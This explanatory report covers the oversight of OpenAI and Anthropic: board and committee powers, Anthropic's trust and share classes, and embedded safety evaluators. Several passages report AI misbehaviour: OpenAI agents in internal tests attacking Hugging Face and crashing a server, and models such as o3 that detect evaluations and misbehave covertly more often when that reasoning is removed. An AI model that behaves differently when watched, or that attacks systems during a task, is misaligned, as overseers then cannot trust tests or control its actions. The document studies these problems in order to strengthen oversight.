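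On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking to the press and said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts.

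There is too little public evidence to tell who was right. A company that holds dangerous information has to enforce rules about it, and may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. The letter itself says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. An honest researcher could then break a rule without knowing it, and a company could also find a pretext to act against one.

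The committee has no known staff of its own, so it depends on employees who are willing to report bad news. If employees believe that talking about risks could get them fired, the committee will hear less of it, even if OpenAI dismissed these three for proper reasons.

OpenAI replied to the letter within a day, but the committee does not appear to have answered it publicly. By mid-November the company had begun placing METR and other outside assessors inside its offices, as the letter had asked. No public evidence links that step to the letter or the committee.

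### Was the board too weak, or rightly overruled?

The events of November 2023 suggest that the board never had as much control as its legal powers implied. It could fire Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. If enough of them had left, the directors would have been running a company that could do little. Altman, facing dismissal, could appeal to people the board needed. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

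The staff's actions can also be seen more favourably. A handful of directors, whom no voter or shareholder had chosen, tried to remove the head of a major company with very little public explanation, and the people who knew the company best stopped them. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras's proposals lend this view some support, though she has not defended this particular revolt. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that AI workers understand the technology sooner and better than regulators do. She would give them a chamber alongside the investors' board, with a veto over a firm's main strategic decisions. The two chambers would choose the top management together, so employees would have had a formal vote on Altman's future.

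However, her proposal relies on workers to balance investors, and at OpenAI the two groups took the same side. Employees are among the company's shareholders today, and those who revolted in 2023 presumably hoped to profit from its growth too. They also had to take sides without seeing most of the evidence about Altman's candour. Only the directors who lost the dispute spoke for the people outside the company who would suffer if a model went badly wrong.

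Employees do not always favour speed. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed the 2026 petition for tools to pace AI development. But no staff revolt brought back the three researchers that autumn. Staff pressure seems much stronger when management and investors agree with the staff.

The board was therefore overruled more because it was weak than because the staff had better judgment. Critics are right that the directors answered to almost nobody and explained themselves badly, and a fuller explanation might have won them more support. But the people who overruled them stood to gain from the company's success, so they are poorly suited to guard against the temptation to risk other people's safety.

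### What the overseers can take, gain and lose

Acting alone, the committee can delay a product, a power that leaves little room for abuse. The Foundation's full board has more power because it can replace the company's directors and, through them, the chief executive. Under the memorandum, the company must also give the Foundation free access to the models, research and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A small group could in theory use this clause to gain the use of a very powerful system. Most of the board's members already help run the company, so the clause adds little to what they could do from their other seats. However, this overlap means that the Foundation is not a separate check on them.

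The Foundation's stake in the company is a more immediate temptation. It had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had said it would spend in a year on causes such as curing diseases. The directors would not keep the money themselves, and they might sincerely believe that an early release would do more good than harm. The rule that company directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to prevent such reasoning, but nobody can check what a director was thinking when voting.

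The company has no formal power to remove the committee's members, which is an improvement on an auditor whom the client can drop. The memorandum also gives no one outside the Foundation the power to remove its directors. The attorney general can go to court over a broken promise, and must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general is also elected, and so answers to voters, whom Hurwicz wanted as the final overseers. But the California Attorney General agreed to the restructuring "solely" on the basis of information and assurances from OpenAI itself.

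OpenAI can also do a lot before the committee has a release to review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, reports that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so it could presumably have ordered a halt to the tests. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack.

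## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company it oversees, so its directors have a financial reason to avoid delays. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict by giving the power to choose most of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company. But when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the terms of the listing gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other shareholder questions.

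### Two special shares

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It does this through a single Class T share, which earns no money and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the listing.

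The founders hold a different special share, Class F, through a company they own together. This share also earns nothing, but it carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, so they decide who fills the other three seats on the board.

The founders can also give away most of their wealth without giving up this control. A founder could part with 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the founders vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two charities that own Anthropic shares have permanently handed their votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Rijo (2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

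The listing cost investors a seat. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who elected each director shortly beforehand, and the prospectus shows what changed:

| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Holders of common stock | The founders' share |
| 1 | Investors with preferred stock | The founders' share |

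Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023 to give investors a direct voice on the board. Public shareholders now together hold 49.9 per cent of the general vote. This matters only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, because the founders' share then follows the split among ordinary shareholders. A serious dispute among the founders about how fast to develop AI could therefore let investors choose three of the directors.

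The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share expires once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. From then on, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace most of the board in one annual election. The trust would still choose the majority, but there would be no bloc of founders to outvote everyone else on the remaining seats.

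Investors have other ways to apply pressure. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, and that suppliers such as Google and Broadcom were among the buyers. Anthropic has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It therefore has to care what its suppliers and lenders think, even if they can never outvote its founders.

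### Why the trustees own nothing

Morley, Berger and Simmerman made the case for this design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023 on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. They were the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic draft it, so they had a reason to present it well. They describe founders who believed that AI might soon be immensely powerful, and that the law did not yet limit AI companies as it limits the makers of other powerful technologies. The trust was meant to commit the company to safety while letting investors earn a profit.

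Anthropic argued when it announced the trust that every ordinary form of accountability pushes a board towards profit, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. It also argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with an AI developer.

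Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to put public safety ahead of profit, but gives the public no way to make them do so. The trust was meant to hold directors accountable by giving people who do not profit from the company control over a majority of board seats.

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1 per cent, each founder would lose about $200 million and a trustee would lose nothing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of these shares, but even the remaining fifth would lose $40 million in value.

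The trustees have no endowment to protect. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable giving, but the fund is separate from the trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). At OpenAI, one foundation handles both charitable giving and oversight.

Owning no shares makes the trustees less likely to be greedy, but they may also gain little from supervising the company well. Officials whose careers benefited from the arrests exposed the corrupt agency that Leonid Hurwicz described. Anthropic's trustees already have successful careers, and several run other organisations. If they read the company's reports quickly and asked few questions, outsiders would probably never find out.

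### Who can check the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly decide whether to keep them. This arrangement resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards, and it works only if the trustees themselves want strict oversight. Annual terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has become lazy or too close to the company, but also one who keeps asking awkward questions.

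Before choosing a new trustee, the trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. They don't have to follow the advice, and it may help them avoid bad appointments, but the process lets the people they supervise comment on each candidate.

If the trustees broke the trust's rules, someone would have to sue them. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can do so, but this one instead serves a purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. Morley and colleagues name the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders as the parties who can enforce it. These parties have the money and motive to sue trustees who stretch their powers to obstruct the company, but a developer and its investors rarely sue an overseer for being too lenient, so trustees who neglected the public would have little to fear. OpenAI's promises to California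 are better in this respect because an elected attorney general can go to court over them.

Shareholders can also change the trust. The original design allowed three routes:

- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board;
- a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent.

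The last route is a failsafe in case the trustees behave badly or the design turns out to be a mistake. The required majority was to rise as the trust's power grew, but the account published in 2023 gives no figures. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, everyone else together has 49.9 per cent, less than a simple majority, so the founders could block any attempt to remove the trust's powers. If the founders wanted to remove those powers themselves, they would need about a third of the remaining votes to meet a two-thirds requirement, or about 70 per cent of them to meet an 85 per cent requirement.

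It would be hard to get around this by changing the company's charter. According to loops, the charter in force in October allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed.

Employees are another possible check. Those who are not founders receive Class E stock, which earns nothing and lets them vote only on certain matters. They lose it if they join a competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, read the whole prospectus and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

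At OpenAI in 2023, employees overruled the board by threatening to leave. A formal employee vote would be more orderly, since everyone would know the rules beforehand and dissenting employees could be counted. Anthropic's staff may also judge safety questions well, because they know the models and many presumably joined out of concern about the risks. But they help build the models, and those who own shares profit when the models sell. Ferreras proposed a workers' veto to balance the power of investors. At Anthropic the founders can already outvote the investors, so a vote that combined employees with founders would mainly restrain the trust, the only body with no stake in the company.

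A founder also has a role in choosing directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle a listed company's board nominations, which would keep Anthropic's executives off its nominating committee. But Nasdaq exempts companies that a single shareholder or group controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating and corporate governance committee, KSL reports.

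### Empty seats

The trust gained its power in stages. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board later grew to seven, and by loops's count the trust had met the deadline by April 2026, with all four of its seats filled after it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

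The majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, who had been a director for about two years, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split along these lines, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

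The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time. Few people are qualified to oversee a company like Anthropic, and many of those who are work for its competitors, customers or suppliers. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. But the trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing someone, and it went months without a majority while the company prepared for one of the most important changes in its history.

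The trust also had vacancies. The only one of the first five trustees still serving in October 2026 was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty.

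Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move is the most troubling part of the record. No evidence suggests that he had been lenient towards the company, and his experience as a trustee may make him a more careful executive. But economists who study regulators worry about this kind of move. A trustee with no shares can still hope for a well-paid job, and other trustees now know that such jobs exist. Making trustees wait several years before joining the company would remove most of that temptation with few drawbacks.

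The trust is not publicly known to have ever opposed Anthropic's management. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, as sensible overseers often do, or had no serious ones. They may also have deferred to the company. The public cannot tell which of these happened. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

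Outsiders now know much more about the trust's rules than they did. On 7 October loops complained that the agreement governing the trust was secret. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque. On 26 October Anthropic published its charter, its bylaws and the agreements for the trust and the founders' company with the prospectus, but it blacked out large parts of its contracts with suppliers. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year, also ends with a commentary from the trust. This gives the trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the company in public, and whether they ever do so will be informative.

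### A gamble on character

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that handing such important decisions to five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The trust depends on its members' character more than most overseers do, because the trustees answer mainly to one another, while regulators answer to ministers and courts, and politicians to voters. The trustees need to be what Hurwicz called intervenors, the incorruptible people he thought were rare. The trust needs five of them, and they must be able to recognise others like them when they retire.

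Mowshowitz is concerned instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports this view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who is now at OpenAI's foundation. None of the four trustees in October 2026 was known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the subjects trustees should have expertise in.

The directors the trust chose also came from outside the field. They were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk. As the head of a drug company, Narasimhan knows something about testing dangerous products before selling them, but neither he nor Liddell has spent a career studying how AI systems go wrong.

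Generalists have some advantages. The crisis at OpenAI began when directors no longer believed their chief executive, and an experienced outsider may spot evasive answers as well as a specialist. Bernanke has dealt with banks that took risks at the public's expense, and Fontaine's background is useful to a company that has been in conflict with the Pentagon. Specialists in AI safety are also more likely to have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the companies they oversee.

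Even so, the trustees need someone who can judge technical evidence without relying on Anthropic's explanation of it. Suppose the company reported that a new model had passed its safety tests but seemed to know it was being tested. A generalist might accept the company's view that the results were reassuring, while a specialist would ask what the model might do when it believed it was not being tested. Trustees who always have to accept the company's interpretation are easy to capture. The METR evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could give the trustees a second opinion, if the trustees hear from them directly. Appointing a specialist to the empty seat would also help, and the trustees could do that themselves.

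### What the trust controls in practice

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. The trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

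That indirect power is still very large. Four directors who did whatever the trustees wanted could appoint a new chief executive and, through that person, decide how Anthropic used its most capable models. The trustees would then face the same temptation the founders face now, and no voter or court would have chosen them. The risk is small now because a trust that tried to take over the company would meet resistance from the founders, the shareholders and probably the staff, whose cooperation it would need. The risk will grow when the founders leave and their special share expires, and by then the models will probably be much more powerful too.

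The trustees have little to gain financially from leniency, apart from the prospect of jobs like Cuéllar's. But advising one of the world's most valuable companies brings influence and interesting work, and a trustee who was often difficult might lose both at the end of a one-year term. These incentives are common among board members and much weaker than a stake worth billions.

The checks on the trustees mostly give power back to the company and its investors. Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague, but outside the trust only the company's executives, founders, employees and investors have a say. They could stop a trustee who tried to seize control or obstructed the company for no good reason, and to that extent they reduce the trustees' own moral hazard, but they could also stop a trustee who was right to obstruct it. None of them represents the people who would be hurt if a model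 caused a disaster. A check that represented those people, such as a right for a state attorney general to sue or to veto changes to the trust, would guard against bad trustees without weakening the trustees' position against the founders.

Anthropic can do almost everything without the trust. The company expects the trustees to focus on extreme risks and stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. They can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also notify them before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

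Nothing comparable seems to apply to model releases. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving such decisions to the board, let alone the trust. If the chief executive decided to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they would first have to hear about it in time, then persuade their directors or replace them. Replacing directors may be too slow to stop a release, since a company can release a model in an afternoon and the trust had left one of its board seats empty for more than four months.

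## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Part-time directors and trustees learn most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers into their offices to investigate firsthand. These embedded evaluators can tell other people what they find, within limits they have negotiated with the company, but they can't dismiss a chief executive or delay a release.

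### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models quickly, just before release. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model that worked against its developers could also do serious harm without leaving the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. And some of the risk depends on facts about people and procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its own use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises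 an alarm.

Models have also become good at noticing tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model that sometimes speculated in its reasoning about whether it was in a test. Deleting that speculation raised o3's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An outsider who can only send questions and read answers can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning. Evaluators who can read the reasoning can still miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such suspicion into words at a rate of only 0.8 per cent.

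Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to assess the whole training run by examining intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it trained on, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to do such work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether companies need it. But its point about timing still holds, because a tester who arrives in the final week can only read about what earlier versions did.

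### The promises of September 2026

Amodei made the first promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He wanted every frontier developer to do the same, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government.

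Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that wording, a company could keep its pledge without giving outsiders anything like an employee's access. The difference between partnering with evaluators and giving them such access became important in November, when OpenAI announced its programme.

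### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had also examined the Hugging Face attack. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. They could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the METR team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

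Anthropic recently had a veto over METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but if it had blocked a review, the public might never have known it existed.

Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR can disclose that it did so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what is missing.

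METR's first assessment under this deeper access ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, at a company that employs thousands. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

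### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

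The fourth, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, to help them improve safety, but will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is probably useful, but Goodfire would be helping OpenAI rather than overseeing it.

The published terms for Apollo and Transluce can be set beside METR's at Anthropic:

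| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
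| What the company can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect |

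METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, but METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies (tokens are the units in which developers sell use of their models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and supplying its devices and workspace.

OpenAI's programme is smaller in some respects, but if Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in nearly four times as many hours as METR did in its first assessment at Anthropic. The main difference between the two programmes is how freely the evaluators can investigate.

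### Saying what they could not see

Apollo Research has published principles for its own work. It thinks outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as a company's internal testers, unless the company can show they don't need it. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

Apollo Research's access at OpenAI is limited in scope, and Apollo treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency." OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even when it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. If information is redacted, Apollo can tell readers how the omission affects its conclusions.

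Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend. Apollo could search the records for proof or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined and the records contained no proof, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment, but could not report that the monitor was off.

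The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a single employee may be mistaken. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the most useful evidence, which is evidence an evaluator would not know to look for.

Meta-transparency lets readers see how heavily a company redacts, which is an improvement over a secret veto. But they can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassment, so they still have to trust the evaluator's description of what is missing.

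Transluce accepted a larger gap. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released ones. In arguing for embedded evaluators, Apollo said that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will have to omit from its public report whatever it learns about those risks by testing unreleased models.

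However, the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because Transluce will be informing directors who have the power to halt a release, which it lacks, and who have no known staff of their own.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

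Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI created the programme without being forced to, and he thinks the company chose good evaluators. But he argues that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. This suggests to him that the company is retreating from the stronger promise to the weaker one. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something better.

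The strongest evidence for his view comes from Transluce, one of the evaluators, which says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees may be nervous about contacting evaluators even when the rules permit it, because Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR.

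OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

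The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the two companies, because Anthropic faced the same problem, though it is a fair reason to start carefully. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, but a month later the company gave METR broader access. Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman said it would. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

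### What METR found at Anthropic

METR criticised Anthropic before it had anyone working inside the company. In May 2026, it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI's contribution to AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to show much about the overall risk.

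The first findings from deeper access came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If AI keeps accelerating AI development, safety work and regulation will have less time to keep up.

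In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

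METR could also compare the public risk report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two side by side. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since 1.97 is below 2 and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But an outsider could not have questioned that wording without seeing the private version.

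These reports suggest that deep access is worth having. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration but changed their minds after what they saw. The public can't check whether the evidence justified that change, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

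They are a weaker test of METR's independence. Amodei had already warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had argued for an industry-wide slowdown on that basis. The finding supported his argument, and news of rapid progress was unlikely to upset investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A harder test would be a report that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, or that a model due to launch the following week was too dangerous to release.

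The arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to act on the reports, and the pressure that followed came from outside it. According to NPR, the reports alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and thought Congress should want to see the full report.

### What might tempt an evaluator

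Gyges answers the question in that essay's title with an unqualified no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to watch it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The last point is the most serious. In Gujarat, an auditor that failed a factory could lose its next fee. METR takes no fee, but a company can refuse it access next time, and access may be worth as much as money to an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models. Free tokens add to the dependence. Gyges values them at millions of dollars and doesn't think an organisation that accepts them is financially independent. Donors and readers do reward an evaluator for finding something important, which gives it a reason to be candid. But an evaluator that expects to work inside a company for years could still justify softening a sentence to keep its access.

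Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof. METR has many other donors, including large foundations and a government institute, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. The funding link therefore seems less worrying than the companies' power to withdraw access.

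Friendship may be harder to deal with than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. People who share friends and an outlook can agree that a risk is acceptable without anyone asking for a favour. But barring everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, and METR's criticism in May shows that these ties don't always prevent an unwelcome report.

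Job offers are another temptation for evaluators' staff, since AI companies can pay far more than a nonprofit can. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but these can't do much if an AI company buys the whole evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, though another firm might have accepted.

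Embedding evaluators in AI companies also creates a hazard that outside testing largely avoided, because the evaluators now hold secrets that others would pay for or steal. METR has worked inside Anthropic and is about to work inside OpenAI, its closest rival. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so someone with early knowledge of its progress could also profit by trading them. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename.

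METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. These incidents give companies a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can copy and take away, but a weaker reason to limit what they can read on a company's own machines.

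### What would keep evaluators honest

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Banning equity removes the most obvious financial incentive to favor the company. The second condition is hard for embedded evaluators to meet in full, because they all depend on the company for access.

Published reports help more because other researchers can criticise METR's methods, and a report that later proved too lenient would damage METR's reputation. METR's November assessment included a contrary calculation that critics could use, in which Anthropic's rate of progress had risen by a factor of only 1.4 when measured against models from all developers. Redaction weakens this check because nobody can criticise evidence they haven't seen.

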